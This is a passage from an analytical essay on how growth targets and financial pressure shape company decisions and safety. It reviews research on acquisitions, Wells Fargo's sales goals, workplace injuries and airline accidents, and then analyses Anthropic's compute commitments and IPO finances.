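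Greve also argued that managers attend to goals one at a time, and reported that the insurance data supported this. A company might address unsatisfactory profit first and turn to its size only once profit is acceptable. Its managers would then be most eager to catch up with larger rivals when the company is financially comfortable. This is closer to the ambition of the established British railways than to the difficulties of a company that can't pay its debts.

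Kim, Haleblian and Finkelstein (2011) studied companies for which growth had become more urgent in *When Firms Are Desperate to Grow via Acquisition*. Haleblian's *A Stream of Research on Acquisitions and Risk* describes two ways a company can become desperate to grow. Its existing business may be growing so slowly that acquisitions are one of the few ways left to expand, or it may have relied on acquisitions for so long that it can't keep growing without more of them.

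Kim and colleagues studied data on American banks from 1994 to 2005 and found that desperate buyers tended to pay higher premiums. The premium is the amount by which a buyer's price exceeds the target's market value. A bank that pays $140 million for a smaller bank worth $100 million has to find improvements worth at least $40 million to avoid a loss.

INSEAD Knowledge, the magazine of the business school where Kim taught, compares this with Quaker Oats' 1994 purchase of the drinks company Snapple. Quaker paid $1.7 billion, which some analysts thought was about $1 billion too much, and sold Snapple 27 months later for $300 million.

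A slow-growing bank may reasonably offer a higher premium if it has more to gain from an acquisition, perhaps because it has spare branches and staff. A high premium therefore does not always mean that the buyer overpaid. Even if desperate banks did overpay, the extra money went to the sellers' shareholders, so most of the buyer's loss was a transfer, not damage to outsiders. The study is good evidence of a link between slow growth and changed decisions, but it offers little evidence on whether those decisions harm third parties.

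Ambitious targets don't always lead to poor investments. Keum's *Strategic Upward Striving* studied companies that were trying to reach a round number in revenue, such as $1 billion, and found no drop in their profitability or in how efficiently they invested. Keum suggests that managers usually build some slack into their goals. Managers who set their own targets can choose ones the company will probably reach, but they lose that freedom when contracts determine how much the company has to grow.

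### Breaking rules while ahead

In *Why "good" firms do bad things* (2010), Mishina, Dykes and colleagues found that manufacturers in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were more likely to act illegally when they performed above their own aspiration level or above outsiders' expectations. Exceeding outside expectations had a larger effect for prominent companies. If shortfalls drive people to take risks, companies that miss their targets should instead break the law more often than those that beat them.

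Mishina and colleagues explain this partly by hubris, since successful managers may believe they won't be caught, and partly by loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Under the updating rule, a very good year raises the next target. If α is 0.3, a company that normally grows 40% a year but doubles its revenue one year will have a growth target of 82% the next. Its managers may start looking for ways to repeat the result before they have missed a target. Jensen's account of overvalued equity, in which managers take desperate measures to defend an inflated share price, describes a similar fear.

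There are other explanations. Breaking the law can raise profits, so some companies may have beaten their targets because they cheated. Investigators may also look more closely at prominent companies and so find more of their violations.

Many of the steps managers take to reach a target are legal. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2004) reports the survey of 401 finance officers that Jensen cites, along with interviews with 20 more. Of those surveyed, 78% would give up economic value to make earnings smoother, so that profits rise steadily.

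Graham and colleagues (2005) found that the executives they studied would rather take actions that could do long-term damage than use the discretion that accounting rules allow. A generous but legal assumption about how long machines will last raises a company's profit without affecting the machines. Postponing maintenance can raise profit by the same amount, but it leaves the machines in worse condition. The executives' preference for changing operations over accounting therefore makes financial pressure more likely to affect how a company runs, and possibly its safety.

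Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal claim in a later article, *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, that companies destroy more value by chasing earnings targets than recent high-profile frauds did. This comparison depends heavily on how much value each company gives up, which is hard to learn from a survey. But the practice is plainly common, and a fraud investigation would not find it.

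### How haste feeds on itself

Employees often have to meet a board's growth target in a hurry. For *The speed trap*, Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning (2002) observed an internet start-up for 19 months to learn how an emphasis on speed affected its decisions. They argued that a company's earlier haste can create its later need for fast decisions.

Spending to grow can leave a start-up's managers less time for their next decision. Suppose a start-up has $12 million and spends $1 million a month more than it earns, which gives it a year to find new money. Its managers quickly decide to hire fifty people so that the company will look bigger to investors, and the monthly shortfall rises to $2 million. The cash will now last only six months, so the managers have to make the next decision faster, with less time to find out whether the hiring was a mistake.

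The haste in this example comes partly from the managers' own decision, although it will feel to them like outside pressure. They could have kept the longer deadline by hiring more slowly. A study of one company can't establish how common such traps are, or whether this company would have done better at a slower pace, since a competitor might have taken its customers.

### Wells Fargo's sales goals

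Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, had a strong financial record and did not need to open more accounts to pay its bills. But its retail division, the Community Bank, expected to sell more accounts, credit cards and other products every year. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which four of the bank's independent directors prepared with an outside law firm, describes how staff came to open accounts without customers' permission.

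The division's leaders set annual sales goals they often knew most people could not meet. Managers called these "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to succeed. Each region passed its share of the goal down to districts and branches. Daily reports ranked managers by sales, and employees could check their own scorecards at any time. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn an extra $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Employees who fell short risked a poor performance review, and some lost their jobs.

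Staff found many ways to meet the goals. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts, and the manager's husband had 21. When the bank began to require that new accounts contain money, some employees moved money from a customer's existing account to make the new account look used. A consultant later identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts opened between 2011 and 2015 that customers may not have authorised.

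Fake sales also made the next year's goal harder to meet. If a branch opens 1,000 accounts that customers want, and demand for them grows 2% a year while the goal grows 10%, the shortfall grows every year.

| Year | Goal | Accounts customers want | Unwanted accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 1,020 | 80 |
| 3 | 1,210 | 1,040 | 170 |
| 4 | 1,331 | 1,061 | 270 |

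By year four, a fifth of the new accounts were unwanted. If the bank had excluded the 80 unwanted accounts when it set the goal for year three, the goal would have been 1,122 instead of 1,210. Regional managers told the division's leaders that the baseline used to set the goals was full of "junk" accounts, but the leaders took the complaints as an attempt to negotiate an easier goal.

The bank's records show a similar pattern. Customers put money into about 90% of new accounts in 2005 but fewer than 80% in 2012. Reported allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013. After that, the goals grew more slowly and both measures improved. The bank also began to police sales more closely, so the improvement can't be credited to the slower growth in the goals alone.

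Better evidence comes from Jump into January, a sales campaign in which the bank gave the same branches higher daily targets every January. From 2008 on, customers put money into a smaller share of the accounts opened in January than of those opened in an average month. The division's leaders heard complaints about the campaign but hesitated to end it. One witness said that Carrie Tolstedt, the division's head, was "scared to death" that ending it would hurt sales for the whole year.

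Senior managers rarely had to tell anyone to cheat. The law firm reviewed 1,341 investigation records and found only nine in which an employee accused a district manager of explicitly directing misconduct. Employees more often blamed their branch managers or the pressure to sell. They seldom mentioned the bonuses, perhaps out of embarrassment. One district manager told a new employee to do whatever it took to meet the numbers "unless it was downright unethical".

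Wells Fargo dismissed about 1% of its retail banking division's workforce each year for sales violations. John Stumpf, the chief executive, took this as proof that the other 99% were honest. But the 1% included only employees who were caught, and because different people were dismissed each year, the share dismissed over several years was much larger. By September 2016, the bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees, and that month it announced that it would end product sales goals in its branches.

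The investigators had an interest in the outcome, because they sat on the board that was supposed to oversee the bank. Bloxham (2017) argued in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* that their report did not get to the root causes. American Banker's *Report that cleared Wells Fargo board of misconduct gets a second look* describes later doubts about the report's treatment of the directors. Tolstedt, whom the report blames most, declined to be interviewed. These are good reasons to doubt how the report divides blame among executives and directors, but they matter less for its figures on accounts and allegations.

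Most of the damage fell on customers, who paid fees on some of the accounts, and on employees. The case is strong evidence that a growth target can lead to harm even at a company that doesn't depend on growth. It is weaker evidence about companies that do, although their sales staff would probably feel at least as much pressure.

### How quickly a company can add managers

The economist Edith Penrose argued in 1959 that a company can grow only as fast as its experienced managers allow. New managers need time to learn how the company works, and the people who teach them have less time for other work. As *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* points out, a company that grows quickly in one period should therefore grow more slowly in the next.

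A company that has 100 experienced managers and doubles in size every year would need 800 after three years. If each manager can train one new manager every two years, the number of experienced managers grows by half each year and reaches only about 340, so each has more than twice as much to look after. The company could hire managers from outside, but the existing managers would have to train them too.

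A company that chooses its own growth targets can slow down until it has enough experienced managers. One that has to double to meet its financial commitments must either operate with too few experienced people or miss its payments. That shortage makes mistakes and misconduct more likely to go unnoticed when employees are under the most pressure.

High staff turnover can also leave an organisation short of experienced managers, even without fast growth. At Wells Fargo's Community Bank, turnover reached 41% in the year to October 2012. Inexperienced bankers who sold well became managers, and many had learned to judge success by sales.

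Buying another company is one way round Penrose's limit, because its managers come with it, but somebody still has to combine the two businesses. Lucini Paioni (2026), in *Acquisitive and organic growth in Penrose’s theory*, finds that the effect of acquisitions on a company's own growth turns positive over time, particularly when the businesses complement each other. That growth may come too late for a company that bought the business to meet payments due this year.

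## Financial pressure and safety: what has been measured

Postponing maintenance to save money does not always cause an accident, so researchers need accident counts to test whether financial pressure makes accidents more common. They also need a change in companies' finances that did not also change how dangerous the work was. They have found such counts mostly for worker injuries, airline accidents and defective products.

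Injured workers are third parties, but unlike a chemical plant's neighbours, they can ask for higher pay or leave a dangerous job. Airline passengers and nursing-home residents are customers, so harm to them shows that a company has become more dangerous but doesn't show that outsiders are harmed.

### Debt, cash and injured workers

Safety spending is tempting to cut when money is short, because the company pays immediately and the benefit, fewer accidents, comes slowly. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched official injury records for 25,380 American workplaces between 2002 and 2009 with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. About 7,900 of the workplaces appeared more than once, so they could compare the same workplace in different years.

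When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by 22 percentage points (one standard deviation), injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year. A workplace of average size and injury rate had 353 employees and about 15 injuries a year, so the increase would add slightly less than one injury. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%.

A company's injuries were unrelated to its debt in later years, so it is unlikely that companies were borrowing to pay for accidents. But Cohn and Wardlaw warn against treating this result as strong evidence that debt causes injuries. Rapid growth is one of the rival explanations they consider. A fast-growing company has many inexperienced workers and heavy workloads, and growth also uses up cash. In that case, expansion would cause both the injuries and the weak finances.

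They therefore looked at three events that changed some companies' cash flow but not others'. In 2004, the United States temporarily let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. In 2007 and 2008, the credit crisis made refinancing difficult for companies whose debts happened to fall due. Changes in the oil price altered how much cash oil producers had available for their other businesses.

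| Event | Workplaces affected | Estimated effect on injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday | Those of companies with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer | Not statistically significant in one test that compared workplaces within the same industry |
| Credit crisis | Those of companies with large debts falling due | 11.9% more | Affected workplaces already differed from the comparison group, and their injury rates were on a different trend |
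| Oil price rises | Non-oil workplaces of oil producers | 8.4% fewer | Only 150 workplaces, belonging to 19 companies |

Cohn and Wardlaw scaled each effect to a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow to make the effects comparable, which required rough estimates of the shocks' sizes. Each test is open to doubt, but the three shocks affected largely different companies, and a rival explanation would have to account for the same pattern in all three. The credit crisis most resembles growth dependence because it hurt companies that needed new money at a particular time.

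By contrast, Filer and Golbe had reported in 2003 that companies with more debt had fewer violations of workplace safety rules. This would fit Jensen's view that debt makes managers run a company more efficiently. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small, that Filer and Golbe did not compare each company with itself over time, and that a company can cut spending in ways that raise the risk of injury without breaking a rule.

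Pressure from lenders may also make workplaces less safe. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) examines companies that breached their loan covenants. Safety worsened for ordinary employees, which the researchers attribute to creditors' pressure to cut costs. However, companies often breach covenants because business is bad, and that alone could raise injuries. If the researchers are right, the same lender control that seems to have restrained financial gambles by oil companies and hurricane-hit businesses can make work more dangerous. For example, making a company cut its training budget could reduce a bank's risk, at least for a while, but increase the risk to workers.

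### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She estimated how an airline's accident rate per departure varied with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue). She used the previous year's margin, so that a drop in profit caused by an accident could not be mistaken for its cause, and controlled for flight length, the airline's experience, and flying abroad or in Alaska.

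In Rose's study, a profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, this would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate was 1.8 times its standard error, so chance could plausibly explain it. But when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average, the estimated effect was larger and more precise. This counts against the explanation that good management makes some airlines both more profitable and safer.

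Rose found the strongest link among the smaller airlines and no clear effect among the largest, although she could not establish from her accident data that the groups really differed. She suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), may watch them more closely.

Rose also examined reports of incidents (hazardous events short of an accident) for 26 airlines between 1981 and 1986. Among small airlines, one extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, but large airlines reported more incidents in more profitable years. Airlines have some discretion over what they report, so a careful airline can look worse than a careless one. Rose argues that if struggling airlines hide incidents, the true effect among small airlines is larger than her estimate.

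Debt can affect safety in either direction. *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety* (Dionne, Gagné and colleagues, 1997) presents a model in which debt can make an airline invest more efficiently, or lead its managers to take less care because others will bear part of the loss. In data on Canadian airlines from 1976 to 1987, the first effect was stronger for financially healthy airlines and the second for troubled ones. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, the evidence that debt affected accidents was limited to airlines that owed more than their assets were worth. This resembles the two-project example, where owners preferred the gamble only above a certain level of debt. But few airlines can keep flying for long with debts that large, so the finding must depend on a small number of airlines.

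Later researchers have not settled the question. *Assessing economic performance and aviation accidents using zero-inflated and over-dispersed panel data* (Pérez-Granja, Pérez-Sánchez and Pérez-Rodríguez, 2024) lists ten earlier studies of airline profits and safety. Six found a link and four did not, but one of those four tested the reverse, whether safety improves profits.

Pérez-Granja and colleagues think the usual statistical method is part of the problem. Most of these studies, like Rose's, used the Poisson distribution, which assumes that the variance of accident counts equals their average. If the counts vary more than that, the method makes the results look more certain than they are. Rose tested her data for this extra variation and found no sign of it. Pérez-Granja and colleagues used quarterly data on American airlines from 1991 to 2018 to estimate first whether an airline would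 have any accidents, and then how many.

More profitable airlines were less likely to have an accident, and their accidents were less severe. But among airlines that had at least one accident, the more profitable ones had more. The first two results support Rose and the third does not, so the evidence is too mixed to claim that profitable airlines are safer overall.

### Late flights, lost bags and recalls

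Poor service is much more common than accidents, so researchers can measure it more precisely. In *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, Phillips and Sertsios (2013) examined late flights and mishandled baggage at US airlines. They used statistical methods to account for the possibility that bad service causes financial trouble by driving away customers. Service worsened when airlines were in financial distress but improved again in bankruptcy.

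This would be surprising if weak finances alone caused poor service, because bankrupt airlines are usually the weakest financially. But an American company can keep operating in bankruptcy while a court suspends most payments on its old debts. An airline that doesn't have to pay interest this month can hire more baggage handlers, and it needs to persuade customers that it will survive. On this reading, payments that are due soon cause the harm, and a company that gets relief from them can recover. However, bankrupt airlines also tend to drop routes, and a smaller timetable is easier to run on time.

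Defective products such as cars and medicines can kill. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) studied product recalls and found that companies with more debt were more likely to have one. This may be because they spend less on quality control, or because they are concentrated in industries with complicated products. Companies also have some choice over when to recall a product, and a company that is short of money has a reason to put off an expensive recall. The number of recalls could therefore understate how many defective products it sells.

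### Companies that just reach their target

These studies all concern debt, profits or cash shortages. Fewer have looked at earnings expectations. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) found that injury rates were 5% to 15% higher at companies that met or just beat stock analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The sample had 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 companies, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), which reprints the researchers' account.

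OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* puts the difference at about one worker in 24 injured each year, compared with about one in 27. In a workforce of 1,000, that would be about 42 workers injured instead of 37.

Companies that missed the forecast presumably had worse results, yet they had fewer injuries, so lack of money can't be the whole explanation. Caskey and Ozel found that the extra injuries coincided with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, the kind of cuts that finance officers told Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal they would make to reach a target. Companies that beat the forecast comfortably were also safer. If a rush of orders had raised both profits and injuries, injuries should have risen at those companies too.

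Peter Madsen found a similar pattern at 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, an accident became 7% less likely for every 10% by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal in either direction. Airlines close to their goal were therefore the most likely to have accidents. Pérez-Granja and colleagues write instead that the study found more accidents at airlines below their goal. In both accounts, airlines that exceeded their goal were safer, but the accounts conflict on airlines that fell short, which matter more for growth dependence.

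Both studies fit the idea that people take risks to meet a target that is just within reach. A company whose growth is far below what it needs can't close the gap by skipping a few inspections, so it might give up on the target or try something larger.

Neither study measured growth itself. Managers can be just as anxious to meet an analyst's forecast that profits will fall. The studies also don't show whether the companies could have paid their bills after missing the target. Studying companies that must grow to meet their obligations would require data on both their contracts and their accidents, and none of the studies discussed here has both.

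Scrutiny from stock analysts may also make companies safer. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, especially where internal oversight was weak or few workers in the industry belonged to unions. Managers were also more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors when more analysts took part. Analysts may choose to follow well-run companies, which could be safer anyway, but the result still weakens the argument that stock-market scrutiny is itself dangerous.

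### Private equity in factories and nursing homes

A private equity fund buys whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aims to sell them at a profit within several years. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021) found that after private equity funds bought publicly traded American companies, injury rates at those companies' workplaces fell and stayed lower. The group includes both researchers from the study of debt and injuries. Their finding is the opposite of what we would expect if debt made workplaces more dangerous.

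They argue that a company that leaves the stock market no longer has to worry about its next quarterly results and can concentrate on running its operations well. This agrees with Caskey and Ozel's finding about forecasts. It also suggests that relief from one kind of pressure can outweigh the debt that a buyout adds. But funds may choose to buy companies with problems they know how to fix.

Gupta, Howell, Yannelis and Gupta (2024) found that going to an American nursing home owned by private equity raised the death rate by about 11% among patients whose choice of home depended on distance. Nurse staffing also fell after buyouts. Private equity homes tended to admit patients who were less likely to die, so a simple comparison would have made these homes look safer than they were. To correct for this, the researchers used the fact that patients usually go to a home near where they live. The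 death rate estimate would be wrong if people who live near private equity homes differ in health in ways that the data do not record, and it may not apply to patients who would travel further for a home they prefer.

These findings are compatible because they concern different people in different industries. Together they show that private equity, or the debt it brings, does not consistently make companies safer or more dangerous.

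### What customers and regulators can see

One possible reason for the difference is how easily others can see a fall in quality. For example, a company might save 100 this year by spending less on care. It would lose 150 next year if customers noticed and went elsewhere, but only 20 in legal claims if they didn't notice.

| | Customers notice | Customers don't notice |
|---|---|---|
| Saving this year | 100 | 100 |
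| Loss next year | 150 | 20 |
| Company that can wait | Keeps spending | Cuts |
| Company that will fail without 100 this year | Cuts | Cuts |

A company that can wait for returns will cut care only if customers can't see the difference. This would explain what happened in the nursing homes, where many patients are too ill to judge their treatment and Medicare, the public insurance programme, pays for much of the short-term care. A home with fewer nurses may therefore lose little revenue.

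A factory owner, by contrast, pays for much of the harm when a worker is injured. Production stops, insurance becomes more expensive, and experienced staff may demand higher wages or leave. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury reduces a company's value by about $99,000, though they advise caution with the figure. A fund that wants to sell a factory for a good price therefore has a reason to pay for training or machinery that prevents injuries.

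The second kind of company in the table will cut care even when customers notice, because it needs the money before they can react. Travellers know when their flight is late, yet troubled airlines still let service decline. Being able to see a decline in quality may therefore protect people better from a greedy owner than from a desperate one. Regulators who can require a minimum number of nurses or ground an aircraft could protect them from both. Rose's suggestion about the FAA's closer supervision of large airlines is consistent with this.

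None of these studies directly tests the effect of visibility. Factories and nursing homes also differ in how they are paid and how many staff they need, and nursing homes care for fragile people. A better test would follow one industry before and after a rule required companies to publish their safety records, and check whether companies in financial trouble responded less than others.

### From common accidents to rare disasters

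Researchers can study falls and sprains because they are so common. The chance variation in a count of accidents is roughly the square root of the count. Suppose one group of companies has N accidents, and an equally large group under financial pressure has 10% more, or 1.1N. The gap is 0.1N, and its chance variation is √(N + 1.1N). A common minimum for a reliable finding is a gap twice the chance variation, which requires N to be at least 840. If pressure doubled the risk, 12 accidents in the first group would be enough.

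| Event | Assumed frequency without pressure | Observation needed in each group to detect a 10% rise | To detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace injury | 4 per 100 workers a year | 21,000 years of one worker's employment | 300 |
| Fatal airline accident | 0.165 per airline a year | 5,100 years of one airline's operation | 73 |
| Disaster at a plant | 1 per 1,000 plants a year | 840,000 years of one plant's operation | 12,000 |

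The frequency for fatal airline accidents is the average in Rose's sample of 726 airline-years, which included about 120 such accidents. She found that profitability had a larger effect on fatal accidents than on all accidents combined, but she measured it less precisely. Only a large effect can be detected in a sample this small, so any effect that is detected is likely to be overestimated. For the plants, even a doubling of the risk would be undetectable unless thousands of them operated for years.

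Rose thought that fatal and non-fatal accidents probably have the same underlying causes, and the same badly maintained engine can cause an emergency landing or a crash. Pérez-Granja and colleagues found that less profitable airlines have more severe accidents, which gives this some support. In other industries, small and large accidents may have largely different causes. In a refinery, a slippery floor will not cause an explosion, and a worn valve may hurt nobody before it causes one.

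An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 killed 15 workers. Cohn and Wardlaw note that the US Chemical Safety Board blamed it partly on a decision not to replace a worn valve because of pressure to cut costs. An independent panel led by James Baker reported in 2007 that BP had taken falling personal injury rates as a sign that its refineries were also controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Most of these studies measure safety by injury rates, which can improve while the risk of a much larger accident grows.

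Financial pressure could affect rare disasters more than common injuries. Neglected floors soon cause more falls, which the company pays for, but a company that neglects a valve may save money for ten years and conclude that the valve didn't matter. Shavell's work on liability shows that owners also have less reason to prevent a disaster that would cost more than the company owns. But managers, insurers and regulators may give much more attention to an accident that could destroy the company than to a minor injury. The injury studies don't measure which of these effects is stronger, so a 5% or 10% increase in injuries can't be used to estimate how much the same pressure would raise the risk of a catastrophe.

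## How AI developers are financed

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have to order computing power long before they know how much of it they can sell. This computing power, which the industry calls compute, consists of the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train models and run them for customers. Outsiders knew few details of how these companies paid for it until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must issue before it sells shares to the public. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. OpenAI, its closest rival, is still privately owned, so much of what we know about its finances comes from journalists who spoke to its investors.

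### From booking chips to selling their use

Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, at most 27% of it on serving paying customers. Most of the rest went to training, research and use by its own staff.

All these uses share one pool of chips. When demand rises, Anthropic can rent extra chips at short notice, usually at a higher price. When demand falls, it can hand idle chips to its researchers, but it still has to pay for them.

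Anthropic's customers have committed to far less future spending than Anthropic has. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) explains that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, many of which can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future purchases, while Anthropic's own minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, were about $265.6 billion, roughly 25 times as much. Anthropic now offers discounts to customers who accept fixed minimum payments over several years.

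Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none supplied more than a tenth. Reuters reported that Meta, one of the largest customers, has been trying to use Claude less as it develops its own models (*Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

New chips can also arrive before the revenue that is supposed to pay for them. In the second quarter, Anthropic earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute. That fell to about $1.72 in the third quarter, when compute cost about 58% of revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears*. Revenue grew by 47% in three months, but compute spending grew faster.

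Investors are supposed to cover any gap between revenue and costs. Anthropic has needed little of their money so far, but its larger bills are still to come. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company has raised $141 billion, still has $131 billion on hand, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that, excluding banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway held more cash in June.

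### A total that kept rising

Reports of how much Anthropic has promised to spend range from $518 billion to $900.9 billion, mainly because they describe different drafts of the prospectus.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the figure | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | Confidential draft seen by Reuters | At least $518bn |
| October | Confidential draft seen by *The Wall Street Journal* | Over $600bn, with $150bn more under negotiation |
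| 26 October | Outside tallies of contracts in the first public version | About $750bn to $807bn |
| 2 November | Amended version | $895.4bn |
| November | Final version | $900.9bn |

Anthropic left its own total blank in October, so journalists added up the contracts it described. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* give the first two totals. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* reports the November amendment, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026) gives the final figure.

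Some of the $383 billion increase came from new or larger contracts. For example, between the September draft and the October prospectus, possible spending with SpaceX rose from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion, and minimum spending with Microsoft rose from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion. The rest may partly reflect wider counting, because Anthropic mentioned other deals in October without describing them. We therefore can't assume Anthropic agreed to the whole increase within two months.

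The contracts also differ in how firmly they bind Anthropic. Tom's Hardware lists these terms for six of the largest:

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (chip leases) | About $161.2bn | Five years per lease | Only after a default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5bn | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
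| Amazon | At least $110bn | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6bn | 2033 | In limited cases, such as late delivery |

The Google and Amazon contracts are take-or-pay. Anthropic wrote in the draft, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference."

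The SpaceX contract will bind Anthropic much less than its size suggests. At full delivery it will cost about $3.1 billion a month, so once either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, Anthropic could leave after paying about $9 billion more. But SpaceX could also cancel, withdrawing the chips when Anthropic has customers waiting for them.

In the final prospectus, about $186.2 billion of the $900.9 billion in commitments came from contracts that are conditional or can be cancelled before performance begins. The remaining $715 billion or so, about 79%, was firm. In September, Reuters had reported that about 80% was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The firm share barely changed while the total grew by almost three-quarters, though the two documents may not define "firm" in the same way.

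### Whether Anthropic can pay

Of the total, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. At that rate, revenue would not cover the commitments due in those twelve months even if Anthropic had no other costs.

Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that it "must grow [its] customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash it needs for these commitments. It also expects its growth rate to decline over time.

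We can use the break-even condition for fixed commitments to estimate how much growth Anthropic needs. In the first half of the year, it spent about 19% of revenue on marketing and on fees to partners that resell Claude. If that share stayed the same in the third quarter, its other non-compute costs, such as salaries, were about $4.5 billion that quarter, or $18 billion a year. To break even over the next twelve months, it would need revenue of about (70.7 + 18) / 0.81 = $110 billion.

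After that, the payments grow. Anthropic owes $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, which leaves $381 billion for the last 39 months, or about $117 billion a year. It would then need average revenue of about $167 billion a year, two and a half times the third-quarter rate.

Anthropic has grown much faster than this so far. By 31 October, its annualised revenue had reached $81 billion, $10 billion more than a month earlier. The table shows what would happen if revenue instead stayed constant until the end of 2030.

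| Annual revenue | Shortfall to September 2027 | Shortfall from then to the end of 2030 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $54bn (a third below October's rate) | $45bn | $297bn | $342bn |
| $81bn (October's rate) | $23bn | $226bn | $249bn |
| $120bn | Surplus of $9bn | $124bn | $115bn |

Anthropic's financial cushion depends on its cash and on how much it raised in November. Reports of its cash differ because they count different things. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) gives the often-quoted figure of $132 billion, which covers cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June. By the end of September the company had $146.6 billion, including unused bank credit lines. A later report in *The Wall Street Journal* put its cash alone at about $96 billion.

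Reports of the listing vary for similar reasons:

| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $81.3bn | 980 million shares sold to the public at $83 each |
| $93.5bn | The same, plus extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy |
| $107.3bn | The first $81.3bn, plus $26bn of shares sold privately to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia |
| $119.5bn | The public sale with the extra shares, plus the private sale |

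Some of the money from Anthropic's IPO went to its founders. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), they sold about $2 billion worth of stock, or more than 23 million of the 980 million shares. If the company sold all the extra shares, it received around $117.5 billion before fees.

Adding the $146.6 billion brings the total to about $264 billion, nearly four times annualised third-quarter revenue. The hypothetical company that doubled its commitments every year had cash worth only half its first-year revenue. If Anthropic's revenue never rose above October's rate, its cushion would last until about the end of 2030. With the lower cash figure and no credit lines, it would run out around mid-2030. If revenue fell by a third, the larger cushion would last until early 2030.

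These rough estimates leave out interest on the leases, taxes and any new contracts, and assume that payments are spread evenly after September 2027. They also treat salaries as cash, although Anthropic pays part of them in shares, and assume that it does not use its rights to cancel. New contracts could matter most, because the company considers access to compute the main limit on AI development and may be unwilling to stop buying it. With its current contracts, Anthropic depends on growth, but it probably has several years before a shortfall would force it to raise more money from investors.

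### A loss of $104 billion that cost little cash

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Of that loss, $94.3 billion came from a change in the estimated value of its financing agreements, not from spending, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026).

Most of these agreements were convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and can exchange the loan for shares now worth the same amount. If the shares triple in value, the right to them is worth $3 billion. The company's accounts then show $2 billion more debt, and therefore a loss of that amount, although no money has left the company. When the investor takes the shares, the debt disappears. The other shareholders bear the real cost because they now own a smaller part of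 the company.

Under the rule, a company reports a charge when its value rises and a gain when it falls, so a successful company's results look worse the faster its value rises. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* lists Anthropic's charge as $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025.

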